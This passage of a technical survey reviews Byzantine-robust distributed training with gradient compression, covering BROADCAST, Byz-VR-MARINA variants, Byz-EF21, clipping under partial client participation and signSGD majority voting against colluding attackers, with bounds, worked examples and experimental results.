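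The theorem also requires very small steps. With 50 workers sharing the 581,012 examples of COVTYPE, one of the datasets in the tests, m is about 11,600. The theorem's limit on the learning rate contains a factor of 1/m², so at ω = 9 it would be roughly 10⁻¹² · μ/L². Zhu and Ling used a learning rate of 0.01, so their experiments test the method under conditions that the theorem doesn't cover.

### Tests against three attacks

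The main tests trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, on COVTYPE and on a dataset about mushrooms. The examples were spread at random over the 50 honest workers, so data heterogeneity was low, which suits a method whose only remaining error comes from heterogeneity. Zhu and Ling used three attacks:

- Gaussian attackers sent the honest average plus noise with variance 30.
- Sign-flipping attackers sent −3 times the honest average.
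- Zero-gradient attackers sent −2.5 times the honest average, so that the average of all 70 uncompressed messages was zero.

Averaging failed under all three attacks. The geometric median with uncompressed gradients did much better with SAGA than without it, so sampling noise mattered. With directly compressed gradients, both versions did worse under Gaussian noise and had large errors under the other two attacks. BROADCAST withstood all three slightly better than uncompressed SAGA with the geometric median. It also beat a version with difference compression but no SAGA. Changing η between 0.1 and 0.001 barely changed the final result.

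Honest workers used RandK, but Zhu and Ling had the attackers use TopK to keep the attacks strong. Random selection would scatter an attacker's message over different coordinates each round, while TopK keeps the coordinates where the attacker can do the most damage. A server that checked the choice of coordinates could catch such attackers, because they tend to pick the same ones. The limit on the number of coordinates still weakened the attacks, and Zhu and Ling give this as the reason BROADCAST slightly outperformed its uncompressed counterpart. The small advantage therefore isn't evidence that compression itself improves robustness. The limit also doesn't fully restrict an attacker in BROADCAST, which could use its reference vector to build up a vector with all coordinates over several rounds.

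Earlier compressed methods did worse on COVTYPE. SignSGD almost completely failed under every attack and didn't converge even without one. Zhu and Ling blame accumulated compression noise. The constant learning rate γ may also have contributed, because signSGD moves every parameter by γ in each round, however small the gradient.

Norm filtering, set to drop the longest 30% of messages, worked well against Gaussian noise but not against the sign-flipping and zero-gradient attacks. With RandK, honest messages are about 3.2 times as long as their gradients. Sign-flipping attackers sent vectors at most 3 times as long as the honest average, zero-gradient attackers at most 2.5 times, and TopK shortened these vectors further. The filter would therefore often remove honest messages.

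Zhu and Ling also trained a small neural network on MNIST with 180 honest and 20 Byzantine workers. BROADCAST reached high accuracy under all three attacks and beat the earlier methods, while signSGD was unstable. Sign flipping was a weak attack here because with 20 attackers among 200 workers, the average keeps (180 − 60)/200 = 60% of the gradient, whereas with 20 among 70 it points opposite to the gradient. Plain averaging therefore worked well against sign flipping, but norm filtering was about 8% less accurate than BROADCAST.

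### Error feedback under the geometric median

Difference compression, as analysed in BROADCAST, needs an unbiased compressor. For TopK and scaled signs, Zhu and Ling combined SAGA and the geometric median with error feedback. A worker's message is then

C(aᵢ) = gᵢ + eᵢ − eᵢ′

where C(·) is the compressor, aᵢ = gᵢ + eᵢ, and eᵢ and eᵢ′ are the stored errors before and after the round. If the server averages, these errors cancel over time, and the usual convergence proof relies on this. A geometric median doesn't add messages linearly, so the errors no longer cancel exactly.

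The resulting bound is much worse than the one for unbiased compressors. Its compression term is proportional to 64(1 − α)D²/α², compared with 2ωD² for SAGA with directly compressed gradients. If workers send 10% of their coordinates, these expressions equal 5,760D² and 18D², a 320-fold difference. In experiments with TopK, however, error feedback withstood all three attacks and ended with errors similar to those of the uncompressed method. Zhu and Ling left a tighter bound to future work.

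### Bit limits in statistical estimation

The failures described so far are specific to particular algorithms, and a better one might avoid them. *Robust Testing and Estimation under Manipulation Attacks* (Acharya, Sun and Zhang, 2021) determines how much damage attackers can do against the best possible algorithm when messages are short, for a simple statistical estimation problem. Each of n users sees one random outcome out of k possibilities and sends ℓ bits to a server, which estimates the probability of every outcome. The attackers see all the honest messages and then replace a fraction φ of them.

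The error is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the true and estimated probability of any event. If 2^ℓ is at most k, the smallest achievable worst-case error is of order

√(k²/(2^ℓ · n)) + φ · √(k/2^ℓ)

up to logarithmic factors. Without a bit limit, it is √(k/n) + φ. Short messages therefore multiply the attackers' contribution by √(k/2^ℓ), and adding more users doesn't reduce it. The table gives this factor for 1,024 outcomes, with constants and logarithms left out.

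| Bits per message | Factor | Attackers' contribution at φ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 0.03 |
| 10 (the full outcome) | 1 | 0.01 |

To achieve this error, each user randomly sorts the k outcomes into 2^ℓ groups and sends the number of the group that contains its own outcome. The server counts the messages compatible with each outcome and corrects for chance matches. A false message then supports about k/2^ℓ outcomes instead of one. Because each user's groups are random, the sets of outcomes that false messages support overlap only partly, and the damage grows with the square root of k/2^ℓ.

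The proof that no method can do better uses a uniform distribution and slightly altered versions of it. Shorter messages make these distributions harder to tell apart, so attackers can make one look like another by changing fewer messages.

These numbers don't apply directly to training. The theorem concerns probabilities over k outcomes, whereas a gradient is a vector of real values. Users also send one message each, while workers send thousands and can refer back to earlier ones, as in BROADCAST. And ℓ doesn't correspond to signSGD's one bit per coordinate, because a signSGD message has d bits in total. The reason for the loss does apply to training, though. When the server learns less from each honest message, false messages have more influence on its estimate.

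*Robust Mean Estimation under Quantization* (Abdalla and Chen, 2026) studies a problem closer to one coordinate of a gradient. Each of n workers holds an independent sample of a real-valued quantity and sends its stochastic sign, as in the method of Jin and colleagues, with λ in place of b. The server estimates the mean as λ times the average sign, as in PRoBit+. With high probability, the error is at most of order max(σ, λ)/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the samples, plus 2φλ caused by the attackers.

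The second term arises because each of the φn false signs can move the estimate by 2λ/n. Adding workers reduces only the first term. A smaller λ reduces both terms but cuts off large values. Abdalla and Chen show that λ must cover nearly the whole range of the samples, or the estimate can be badly biased.

In the earlier example with ten attackers among 110 workers and b = 0.1, the attackers' term is 2 × (10/110) × 0.1 ≈ 0.018, more than the average gradient of 0.01.

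This result applies to a single round of averaging when workers draw their data from the same source. It doesn't set a lower limit on the error of a whole training run, because λ can change between rounds. If sampling noise fades and workers send differences from a reference vector, the values they send get smaller during training. A smaller λ then covers them, and the attackers' term shrinks in proportion to λ.

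## 2022 to 2024: compressing changes in the gradient

BROADCAST reduced compression noise by having workers send differences from a reference vector, but its theorem applies only when compression is very light. Gorbunov and colleagues traced part of the problem to SAGA, the variance-reduction method BROADCAST uses. Proofs for SAGA rely on gradient estimates that are correct on average, but the output of a robust aggregation rule generally isn't. Even with no attackers and the same data on every worker, the known guarantees for SAGA with a geometric median are far worse than those for SAGA on a single machine.

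Byz-VR-MARINA adds protection against attackers to MARINA, an earlier compressed method (VR stands for variance reduction). MARINA's gradient estimates are already biased, so a little more bias does limited harm. Workers mostly send the change in their gradient since the last round, and only occasionally the gradient itself.

### One round of Byz-VR-MARINA

The server keeps a vector g, its current estimate of the honest workers' average gradient. One round has five steps:

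1. The server decides at random whether this is a full round, which happens with a small probability q. It sends the decision and g to all workers.
2. Every worker updates its copy of the parameters: θ′ = θ − γg.
3. In a full round, worker i computes the gradient at θ′ over all its m examples and sends it uncompressed.
4. In any other round, it picks b examples at random, computes their average gradient at both θ′ and θ, and sends the compressed difference Q(Δᵢ).
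5. The server applies a robust rule to the full gradients or, in other rounds, to the vectors g + Q(Δᵢ). The output is the new g.

The rule in step 5 must work without being given the distance between honest messages, because that distance changes during training. Krum and both medians meet this requirement when combined with bucketing. Gorbunov and colleagues bound the squared error by cφ times the average squared distance between pairs of honest messages, where the constant c describes the rule's robustness. This average is about twice the honest spread, so κ is roughly 2cφ.

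### Shorter steps, smaller spread

The three workers in the earlier example have losses (θ − 1)²/2, (θ − 2)²/2 and (θ − 10)²/2. At θ = 4 their gradients are 3, 2 and −6, a spread wide enough that an attacker can send a harmful value without standing out. When θ moves to 4.1, each gradient rises by 0.1. Honest workers that send only this change therefore send identical messages, and any robust rule returns 0.1.

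Most losses don't match this neatly, but a gradient can't change much over a short step. If the curvature of the loss is at most L, the gradient changes by at most L times the length of the step. For B = 0, Gorbunov and colleagues show that the average squared distance between pairs of honest vectors is at most

4qζ² + 4(1 − q) · [ωL² + (1 + ω)(L₁² + L₂²/b)] · E‖θ′ − θ‖²

L₁ measures how differently workers' gradients change after the same step, and L₂ measures the same for one worker's examples. L₁ is zero for the three workers above, although their data are very uneven. Compression noise still appears as ω, but ω now multiplies the squared length of the step instead of the squared length of the gradient. A step ten times shorter makes this part of the bound 100 times smaller.

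If all workers have the same data, ζ = 0 and the whole bound shrinks to zero as training settles, so Byz-VR-MARINA can reach any accuracy. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved in 2021 that a method can't reach arbitrary accuracy under attack if it ignores which worker sent which gradient, even when the data are identical, but their proof assumes that the noise in the gradients persists. Variance reduction makes that noise fade, so the two results don't conflict.

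### The guarantee and the price of rare full rounds

For B = 0 and a small enough learning rate, Gorbunov and colleagues proved that after T rounds

E‖∇ℒ(θ̂)‖² ≤ 2Φ₀/(γ(T + 1)) + 24cφζ²/q

where θ̂ is a random choice among all the parameter vectors visited during training and Φ₀ depends on the starting point. Unlike the theorem for BROADCAST, this one doesn't require a convex loss and places no limit on ω. The second term is the residual error. Since no method can guarantee less than a constant times φζ², the result is within a factor of order 1/q of the best possible.

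The factor 1/q comes from how the squared error of g changes from round to round. According to the proof, each round removes on average at least a fraction q/2 of the old error, while heterogeneity adds at most 12cφζ². The two effects balance when the squared error is 12cφζ² divided by q/2, which is 24cφζ²/q.

A larger q would lower this bound but make full rounds more frequent. Gorbunov and colleagues set

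q = min{b/m, 1/(1 + ω)}

On average, full rounds add no more computation than the other rounds when q ≤ b/m, and the same is roughly true of bandwidth when q ≤ 1/(1 + ω).

RandK that sends a tenth of the coordinates has ω = 9, so q can be at most 0.1. If workers always use their whole dataset, b/m = 1 and only compression limits q. Compression then multiplies the residual bound by 10, from 24cφζ² to 240cφζ². Small batches can increase the bound even more. A worker that uses 1% of its examples per round needs q = 0.01, which multiplies the bound by 100 with or without RandK.

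Full rounds also use up part of the communication saving. Suppose workers send 1% of the coordinates of a ResNet-18 gradient, so that a compressed message takes about 0.77 MB, and q = 0.01. The average message is then

0.01 × 44 + 0.99 × 0.77 ≈ 1.2 MB

which is 37 times smaller than a full gradient instead of 57 times. The average also hides the peak. In one round out of 100, all workers send 44 MB at once, and on a slow connection that round takes 57 times as long as the others. Rammal and colleagues warn that this cost can make the algorithm impractical.

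### Version 2.0: each worker builds on its own estimate

Rammal and colleagues changed one line of the algorithm and called the result Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0. In the original, the server reconstructs worker i's gradient by adding the compressed change to the shared vector g. In version 2.0, it adds the change to its last estimate for that same worker:

- Original: gᵢ ← g + Q(Δᵢ)
- Version 2.0: gᵢ ← gᵢ + Q(Δᵢ)

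The difference matters because g contains whatever the attackers got past the robust rule. Suppose the attackers shift the rule's output by 0.01 in the same direction every round. In the original algorithm, all honest vectors in the next round start from the shifted g, so the shifts add up until the next full round. With q = 0.01, that takes 100 rounds on average, and by then the estimate is off by about 1. The robust rule can't correct this drift because the drift moves all honest vectors equally. In version 2.0, the honest estimates contain nothing from the attackers and are right on average, so the error stays at 0.01.

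The server now has to store one vector per worker, as in BROADCAST. The honest vectors also differ by the full data heterogeneity in every round, not just in full rounds. But the resulting error no longer carries over into the next round, and for B = 0 the residual error is

(8cφ + √(8cφ/(n − f))) · ζ²

with no 1/q. If there is at least one attacker, this is of order φζ² for a fixed c, which matches the lower bound.

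The drift probably explains the difference in speed better than the difference in residual error. A full round in the original algorithm replaces g completely, so it leaves a squared error of at most 4cφζ². In other rounds, the new error is proportional to the step and doesn't depend on ζ. Gorbunov and colleagues bound both kinds of round with a single inequality, which magnifies the error of the full rounds by a factor of order 1/q. Bounding the two kinds separately gives a residual error of 8cφζ² for the original algorithm as well.

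Version 2.0 also permits larger steps, which is a more solid gain. For one dataset in their tests, Rammal and colleagues calculated that the theory allows a learning rate of 0.0004 for the original and 0.02 for version 2.0, 50 times as large.

### Byz-DASHA-PAGE: no full rounds

Version 2.0 still needs full rounds, because nothing else corrects the compression errors that build up in gᵢ. Byz-DASHA-PAGE, which Rammal and colleagues introduced in the same paper, corrects them a little in every message. Each worker keeps a private estimate hᵢ of its own gradient, and the worker and the server both hold the copy gᵢ. A round at worker i has three steps:

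1. Compute a new private estimate hᵢ′. With probability q, this is the exact gradient over all local examples. Otherwise, it is hᵢ plus the change in gradient on a random batch.
2. Send the message Q(hᵢ′ − hᵢ − a(gᵢ − hᵢ)).
3. Add the message to gᵢ, as the server does too.

The server then applies the robust rule to the copies gᵢ. In the message, hᵢ′ − hᵢ is the change in gradient, and the term containing a removes a fraction of the error left in the server's copy. With a = 1/(2ω + 1), the expected squared error shrinks by a fraction a per round if the gradient stays the same. For RandK at 10%, a is 1/19, so the expected squared error halves in about 13 rounds.

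Workers still occasionally compute an exact gradient, but they never send it uncompressed during training, so the probability q = b/m no longer depends on ω. The theorem assumes that the server starts with each worker's exact gradient, which requires one uncompressed message from each worker before training. The residual error is the same as for version 2.0.

### Biased compressors and two-way compression

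The proofs for these three algorithms need unbiased compressors, which excludes TopK. Rammal and colleagues designed Byz-EF21 for biased ones. Each worker sends C(∇ℒᵢ(θ) − gᵢ), the compressed difference between its exact gradient and the server's copy, and both the worker and the server add this message to gᵢ. This error feedback comes from EF21, which Richtárik, Sokolov and Fatkhullin published in 2021.

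Suppose, as in the earlier example of error feedback, that the gradient is (2.5, 1) in every round and TopK sends one coordinate. If the server's copy starts at zero, the worker sends 2.5 for the first coordinate in round one and 1 for the second in round two. From then on, the copy equals the gradient. With the older form of error feedback, the worker would keep alternating between the first coordinate and an accumulated value for the second. Its messages would keep changing, and these differences would add to the spread among honest workers' messages.

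A variant, Byz-EF21-BC, also compresses the server's messages. The server keeps the true parameters θ and a public copy w, and sends only the compressed difference C(θ − w). The workers add this difference to w and compute their gradients at w. With ResNet-18, sending 1% of the coordinates takes 0.77 MB per message in either direction. Compressing only the workers' messages, as the other algorithms do, cuts total traffic by just under half.

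Rammal and colleagues' claim that this is the first provably Byzantine-robust algorithm with compression in both directions is true at most for methods that keep gradient magnitudes. Majority voting already used one bit per coordinate in each direction, and with Election Coding it can withstand attackers who send arbitrary messages.

For B = 0, both EF21 methods have a residual error of

(8cφ + √(8cφ)) · ζ²

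The square root greatly increases the factor in front of ζ² when there are few attackers. At cφ = 0.04 and without the constants, the factor is 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.24 instead of 0.04. With the constants, it is 0.89. Unbiased compressors avoid most of this increase because their errors are independent and largely cancel in the average, whereas biased errors can all point the same way.

The square root can be avoided, though. The proof splits the server's error into a part from the robust rule and a part from compression, with a free weight s, and the residual error is 8cφ(1 + s)ζ². Rammal and colleagues chose s = 1/√(8cφ), which allows the largest step sizes. Setting s = 1 instead gives a residual error of 16cφζ², or 0.64ζ² in the example, and reduces the allowed step sizes by at most a factor of √2.

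Rammal and colleagues also describe the two algorithms as the first provably Byzantine-robust methods with error feedback, but Ghosh and colleagues had proved a bound for norm filtering with error feedback in 2019. Rammal and colleagues cite that work only as a method that selects messages by length.

The claim holds in a narrower sense. In Byz-EF21, compression slows training by a factor of about 1/α but, unlike in the earlier method, doesn't affect the residual error. The theorem also covers workers with different data, which the earlier theory does not.

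### The guarantees compared

The table gives the number of rounds needed to bring the expected squared gradient below ε², as a multiple of 1/ε² and omitting constant factors. In the table, M = max{(1 + ω)², (1 + ω)m/b} and R = √(1/(n − f)) + √(cφ). For Byz-EF21-BC, α′ is the contraction constant of the server's compressor.

| Method | Rounds | Residual error, B = 0 | Byzantine fraction must be below, B > 0 |
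|---|---|---|---|
| Byz-VR-MARINA | 1 + √M · (√(1/(n − f)) + √(cφ · max{ω, m/b})) | 24cφζ²/q | q/(48cB) |
| Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0 | 1 + √M · R | (8cφ + √(8cφ/(n − f)))ζ² | 1/((8c + 4√c)B) |
| Byz-DASHA-PAGE | 1 + (ω + √m/b) · R | (8cφ + √(8cφ/(n − f)))ζ² | 1/((8c + 4√c)B) |
| Byz-EF21 | (1 + √(cφ))/α | (8cφ + √(8cφ))ζ² | 1/(8c(√B + B)²) |
| Byz-EF21-BC | (1 + √(cφ))/(αα′) | (8cφ + √(8cφ))ζ² | 1/(8c(√B + B)²) |

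The last column applies when the differences between workers grow with the gradient. If B = 0, only the robust rule limits how many attackers can be tolerated.

This example has 100 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, and c = 1. Each worker computes exact gradients and sends a tenth of the coordinates. In Byz-EF21-BC, the server also sends a tenth. The last column assumes B = 0.5.

| Method | Relative number of rounds | Residual error, B = 0 | Byzantine fraction must be below |
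|---|---|---|---|
| Byz-VR-MARINA | 8.0 | 9.6ζ² | 0.4% |
| Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.38ζ² | 17% |
| Byz-DASHA-PAGE | 3.7 | 0.38ζ² | 17% |
| Byz-EF21 | 12 | 0.89ζ² | 8.6% |
| Byz-EF21-BC | 120 | 0.89ζ² | 8.6% |

With B = 0.5, the theorem for the original algorithm doesn't cover the four attackers in this example. Small differences in the number of rounds mean little, since the formulas omit constants. But the gap widens with small batches. If workers use 100 of 10,000 examples per round, the first three figures become about 67, 11 and 4. The high figures for the EF21 methods are worst cases in which TopK keeps no more of the gradient than a random choice would.

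### Tests on linear classifiers

Both groups tested their algorithms on logistic regression with small public datasets, using batches far smaller than the full data. Their attacks included sign flipping, label flipping, A Little Is Enough and inner-product manipulation.

Gorbunov and colleagues first gave four honest workers and one attacker access to the same complete dataset. The server used a coordinate-wise median with buckets of two. Byz-VR-MARINA approached the exact solution at a linear rate (the error shrinks by a roughly constant fraction per round), both with and without RandK compression at 10%. None of the comparison methods did, including SGD with momentum and DIANA, an earlier algorithm that compresses gradient differences. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, compression reduced the total number of bits needed to reach a given accuracy, because the saving per message outweighed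 any extra rounds.

In a second test, Gorbunov and colleagues divided the data among 15 honest workers and added five attackers. Without compression, Byz-VR-MARINA was best when there was no attack and under the two attacks that exploit honest variation, while SGD with momentum was best against sign and label flipping. With RandK at 10%, Byz-VR-MARINA beat the other compressed methods in every case except sign flipping, where it progressed more slowly but seemed likely to reach a better solution. They call this setting heterogeneous, but they shuffled the data before dividing it, so the workers' datasets differed only by chance. The test therefore provides little evidence about the residual error, which depends on ζ.

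Rammal and colleagues split the data without shuffling, which made the workers' datasets more uneven. They used 16 workers, three of them Byzantine, with RandK at 10% and batches of 1% of the local data. Version 2.0 and Byz-DASHA-PAGE converged faster than the original, fluctuated less and reached a lower error. The gap was largest under sign and label flipping. When all workers had the same data, both methods still outperformed the original under every attack, and Byz-DASHA-PAGE did best.

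They measured the residual error directly on a simple quadratic problem with 100 parameters. Twenty honest workers formed two equal groups with different losses, and eight attackers copied the behaviour of the first group. Such attackers look exactly like honest workers but pull the result towards one side. With RandK sending five coordinates, Byz-DASHA-PAGE on average converged faster than Byz-VR-MARINA over 15 runs and ended closer to the solution, whether the aggregator was plain averaging or either of the two medians. The learning rates were ten times the theoretical limits, so the lower error of Byz-DASHA-PAGE doesn't show that the factor 1/q in the original theorem is real. Steps that large may let errors build up between full rounds in a way that the theorem excludes.

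Rammal and colleagues tested the biased compressors under extreme compression, with workers sending one coordinate out of 68 or 300, depending on the dataset. Byz-EF21 with TopK converged faster than Byz-VR-MARINA with RandK before both stopped improving. Byz-EF21 also beat the newer unbiased methods, Byz-DASHA-PAGE and Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0, under three attacks on the smaller problem, but Byz-DASHA-PAGE was clearly better under every attack on the larger one. Byz-EF21 therefore didn't perform consistently worse, even though its theoretical bound is worse.

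### Clipping when only some workers take part

These algorithms assume that every worker takes part in every round. In federated learning, a phone may be offline or have a low battery, and a server with millions of clients contacts only a few in each round. When the server samples clients this way, attackers can be a minority overall but a majority in a particular round. If 5 of 20 clients are Byzantine and the server picks 4 at random, at least 3 of the 4 are Byzantine in about 3% of rounds. No robust rule works in those rounds, and one such round is enough to ruin the model.

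An earlier method by Data and Diggavi avoided this by requiring at least three times as many participants per round as there are attackers in total. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, instead limited the damage of a bad round. Their algorithm, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, adds clipping to Byz-VR-MARINA. Before the server applies the robust rule, it shortens every compressed change that is longer than

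λ = 2L · ‖θ′ − θ‖

to length λ and leaves its direction unchanged. Even if all sampled workers are Byzantine, they can then move g by at most a constant times λ. Because λ is proportional to the last step, this limit tightens as training settles. Clipping works so well here because workers send changes, whose honest size the server can bound from the step it has just taken. The sizes of full gradients offer no such yardstick.

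An honest change in gradient is at most L‖θ′ − θ‖ long, but RandK can make it up to d/K times longer, so setting the clipping level λ to 2L‖θ′ − θ‖ may shorten some honest messages. A second theorem sets λ to (d/K)L‖θ′ − θ‖ instead, so that clipping never affects honest workers. But when RandK keeps 10% of the coordinates, attackers can then send messages five times as long as under the first level, and the learning rate has to be smaller to compensate.

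Full rounds are still necessary, and the server can't clip full gradients in the same way, so it samples more workers in these rounds to keep the attackers within the robust rule's limit. With 5 attackers and a rule that tolerates 40%, it needs at least 13 workers. The residual error still contains 1/q, and q should now also be no larger than the fraction of workers in an ordinary round. But training converges even if the server contacts only one worker in each ordinary round. Malinovsky and colleagues prove the same convergence rate as with full participation when enough workers participate to rule out a Byzantine majority and the attackers' term dominates the bound.

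They tested the algorithm on logistic regression with 15 honest and 5 Byzantine clients, all with the same data, and sampled 20% of them per round. They also designed an attack for this setting, called shift-back, in which the attackers follow the protocol until they are a majority of the sampled clients, then send the vector from the current parameters to the starting point to undo the model's progress. Under this attack, the model stayed at its starting point without clipping but converged to the exact solution with it, using less total computation than training with all 20 clients. The clipping level changed the speed of convergence but not the final result. These runs used no compression, so they don't test how clipping interacts with compression noise.

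Variance reduction is known to work poorly on neural networks, so Malinovsky and colleagues replaced it with momentum when training one on MNIST. They have no proof for this variant, in which the server clips the difference between each client's momentum vector and the server's previous estimate. With 20 clients, 5 of them malicious, and uneven data, the method did at least as well with clipping as without it under all four attacks. Without clipping, neither the coordinate-wise median nor the geometric median withstood the shift-back attack.

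## 2022 to 2025: majority voting against colluding attackers

Methods that compress changes in the gradient need reference vectors, robust aggregation rules and sometimes full rounds. A majority vote on signs needs none of these, but it is proven to tolerate any minority of attackers only when they are blind. Between 2022 and 2025, three groups calculated how many attackers the vote withstands when the attackers know the true gradient and collude. The limit is well below half of the workers unless honest workers' signs are almost always correct.

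### The strongest attack in a single round

A colluding attacker can send only +1 or −1 for each coordinate. The server counts the votes for each coordinate separately, so a vote on one has no effect on the others. An extra wrong vote can never turn a wrong result into a correct one.

With learning rate γ, one step changes the loss by roughly −γ · Σ gⱼVⱼ, where gⱼ is the true gradient in coordinate j and Vⱼ is the winning sign. A correct winning sign lowers the loss by γ|gⱼ|, and a wrong one raises it by the same amount. Attackers therefore do the most damage by always sending the opposite of the true sign, which makes a wrong result as likely as possible in every coordinate. Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025) state this as a theorem in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*.

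Subtler attacks have no advantage in a single round. A Little Is Enough hides malicious values among honest ones, which doesn't help because majority voting doesn't screen for outliers. In CIFAR-10 tests in *Sign-Based Gradient Descent With Heterogeneous Data* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a vote on stochastic signs withstood this attack and Gaussian noise better than it withstood sign flipping.

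The theorem doesn't cover attackers that plan over many rounds. Such attackers might do less damage at first so they can steer the model towards a particular bad solution later.

### How many colluders the vote tolerates

If all f attackers send the wrong sign, only the n − f honest workers can cast correct votes. Each does so with probability p, the sign accuracy. The correct side wins on average if

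(n − f)p > n/2, or equivalently φ < 1 − 1/(2p)

The limit reaches one half only if honest workers never make mistakes. It is one third for p = 75%.

Suppose there are 27 workers and p = 0.6. The correct side needs more than 13.5 votes, and the limit on φ is one sixth, so the vote tolerates at most four colluders. With seven attackers, the 20 honest workers cast 12 correct votes on average, which is too few if the attackers collude, because colluders add no correct votes. Seven blind inverters would each vote correctly by accident 40% of the time, adding 2.8 votes on average and raising the total to 14.8, enough for a majority.

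| Attackers among 27 workers | Expected correct votes, blind | Expected correct votes, colluding | Vote is right, blind | Vote is right, colluding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 86% | 86% |
| 4 | 15.4 | 13.8 | 77% | 56% |
| 5 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 75% | 45% |
| 7 | 14.8 | 12.0 | 70% | 25% |
| 13 | 13.6 | 8.4 | 52% | below 0.1% |

Adding workers makes the vote more accurate only if the fraction of colluders is below the limit. Above the limit, adding workers makes a wrong result more likely. With 70 colluders among 270 workers, the same fraction as 7 in 27, the vote is right about 1% of the time.

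Jin and colleagues give a formula that covers both kinds of attacker. If an attacker votes wrongly with probability q, the correct side wins on average when

f < (n − f) · (2p − 1)/(2q − 1)

A colluder has q = 1, which gives the threshold above. A blind inverter has q = p, so the fraction equals 1 and the honest workers only need to outnumber the attackers. For attackers in between, such as q = 0.8 when p = 0.6, the limit is a quarter of all workers.

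In this formula, p is the average accuracy of the honest workers, so some can be much less accurate than others. Jin and colleagues checked this with 30 simulated workers whose error rates differed at random. Training succeeded when the average error rate was below one half and failed when it was above. In a small group, having a correct majority on average doesn't quite guarantee having one in more than half of the voting rounds, so their full theorem adds a second condition, which matters less as the group grows.

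### Three versions of one result

The 2020 theory of Election Coding already includes the same condition, with the accuracy of a local majority in place of p. Setting q = 1 in the general formula also gives |Σ gᵢ|/b, the limit that Jin and colleagues derived for stochastic signs in the same year.

Akoun and Meyer (2022), in *SIGNSGD: Fault-Tolerance to Blind and Byzantine Adversaries*, stated the threshold 1 − 1/(2p) for the plain vote and derived a convergence rate from it. They also dropped the assumption that noise is symmetric with a single peak, but this gains little, because skewed noise can push p below one half. Their proof contains a small error. It uses Chebyshev's inequality to bound the probability of a wrong sign by 1/(2S²), where S is the signal-to-noise ratio, but without symmetry the inequality gives only 1/S². Correcting this multiplies the noise term in their rate by √2.

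Mengoli and colleagues reached the same threshold in 2025 with nearly the same proof. They say the 2024 paper by Jin and colleagues is the only other work they know of that argues that the vote is Byzantine tolerant, and they don't mention Akoun and Meyer. They object that Jin and colleagues describe attackers by a probability q, although a Byzantine worker may do anything, and that one of the bounds contains an unspecified constant. But they show that the two limits agree when q = 1. Their main additions are the theorem about the strongest attack and a convergence rate that assumes symmetric noise.

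### Recalculating the convergence rate

The rate in the 2025 paper needs a correction, because the theorem and its proof give different formulas. The proof applies Cantelli's inequality to the number of correct votes, which yields

P(wrong vote) ≤ √((1 − φ)p(1 − p)) / (2√n · ((1 − φ)p − ½))

A lemma in the same paper shows that √(p(1 − p)) is at most 2(p − ½)/S. Substituting this gives

P(wrong vote) ≤ A/(S√n), with A = √(1 − φ) · (p − ½)/((1 − φ)p − ½)

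The last line of the proof gives the bound as 1/(4S√n), but it should be 1/(S√n). With 101 honest workers, no attackers, uniform noise and S = 0.13, the printed formula gives an upper bound of 19% on the probability that the vote is wrong, but the actual probability is 22%. The corrected bound is 77%, which is valid but loose.

The theorem keeps the factor of ¼ but has √((1 − φ)p) in the numerator instead of √(1 − φ) · (p − ½). This version holds, though not for the reason given in the proof. Under the noise assumption, Gauss's inequality implies that 1 − p is at most 2/(9S²), and substituting this bound into the first formula proves the theorem.

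With the correction, the convergence rate under colluding attackers is the rate for blind attackers with A in place of 1/(1 − 2φ). For four attackers among 27 workers and p = 0.6, this factor is 1.4 if the attackers are blind and 8.3 if they collude. For the colluding case, the theorem as stated gives 16, and the last line of its proof gives 2.1.

### Less tolerance near a solution

These rates are derived for a constant p that stays above 1/(2(1 − φ)) in every coordinate and every round. In real training, the noise remains as the gradient shrinks towards zero, so p falls to one half and the tolerable fraction 1 − 1/(2p) falls to zero. Mengoli and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that Byzantine tolerance ends when gradients become small, and they suggest momentum as a remedy.

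Suppose the noise is normal and a quarter of the workers collude. The honest workers then need p above 2/3, which requires a signal-to-noise ratio S of at least 0.43. A batch of 64 examples cuts the noise by a factor of 8, so the gradient must be at least 0.43/8 ≈ 0.054 times σ, the standard deviation of a single example's gradient. The colluders win on average in every coordinate where the gradient is smaller than this.

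| Colluders | Sign accuracy needed | Smallest gradient at which honest workers win, batch of 64 | Same, batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.6% | 0.017σ | 0.006σ |
| 25% | 66.7% | 0.054σ | 0.019σ |
| 33% | 75.0% | 0.084σ | 0.030σ |
| 48% (13 of 27) | 96.4% | 0.225σ | 0.080σ |

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and its loss is θ²/2, so the gradient is θ and the solution is 0. Let σ = 1, with a batch size of 64 and a quarter of the workers colluding. When θ is above 0.054, the honest workers usually win the vote and θ falls. When θ is between 0 and 0.054, the colluders usually win and θ rises. With small steps, θ therefore hovers around 0.054, or around −0.054 if it started below 0, however long training runs. Adding workers makes θ fluctuate less but doesn't bring it closer to 0. Blind attackers can't hold θ there, because the vote against them is always at least slightly more likely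 to be right than wrong.

A weaker convergence claim still holds. The theorem lets the batch size grow with the number of rounds T, so the region where colluders win the vote shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The coordinates in that region are small and add little to the total gradient, which can still fall at a rate of 1/√T. However, the noise term no longer shrinks as the number of workers grows. With a fixed batch size b, colluders can keep the total gradient at a level proportional to ‖σ‖₁/√b.

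### Tests with 27 workers

Mengoli and colleagues tested the effect of batch size on a quadratic loss with 1,000 parameters and on MNIST. In the quadratic test, attackers knew the exact gradient. For MNIST, the researchers split the training images among 27 workers and trained a small convolutional network.

| Batch size | Rounds | Result on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 500 | No convergence with more than 33% attackers |
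| 256 | 200 | No convergence with 48% attackers |
| 512 | 200 | Convergence with up to 48% attackers |

The pattern fits the theory, since larger batches give more accurate signs. The number of steps can't explain it, because the small-batch runs took more steps. But each result comes from a single run, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The MNIST attack was also weaker than the one in the theorem. The attackers didn't know the true gradient, so they took a majority vote on their own estimates and all sent the opposite of the result. If each estimate is right 60% of the time, the majority of 13 attackers is wrong in about 23% of coordinates, and in those coordinates all 13 vote for the correct sign.

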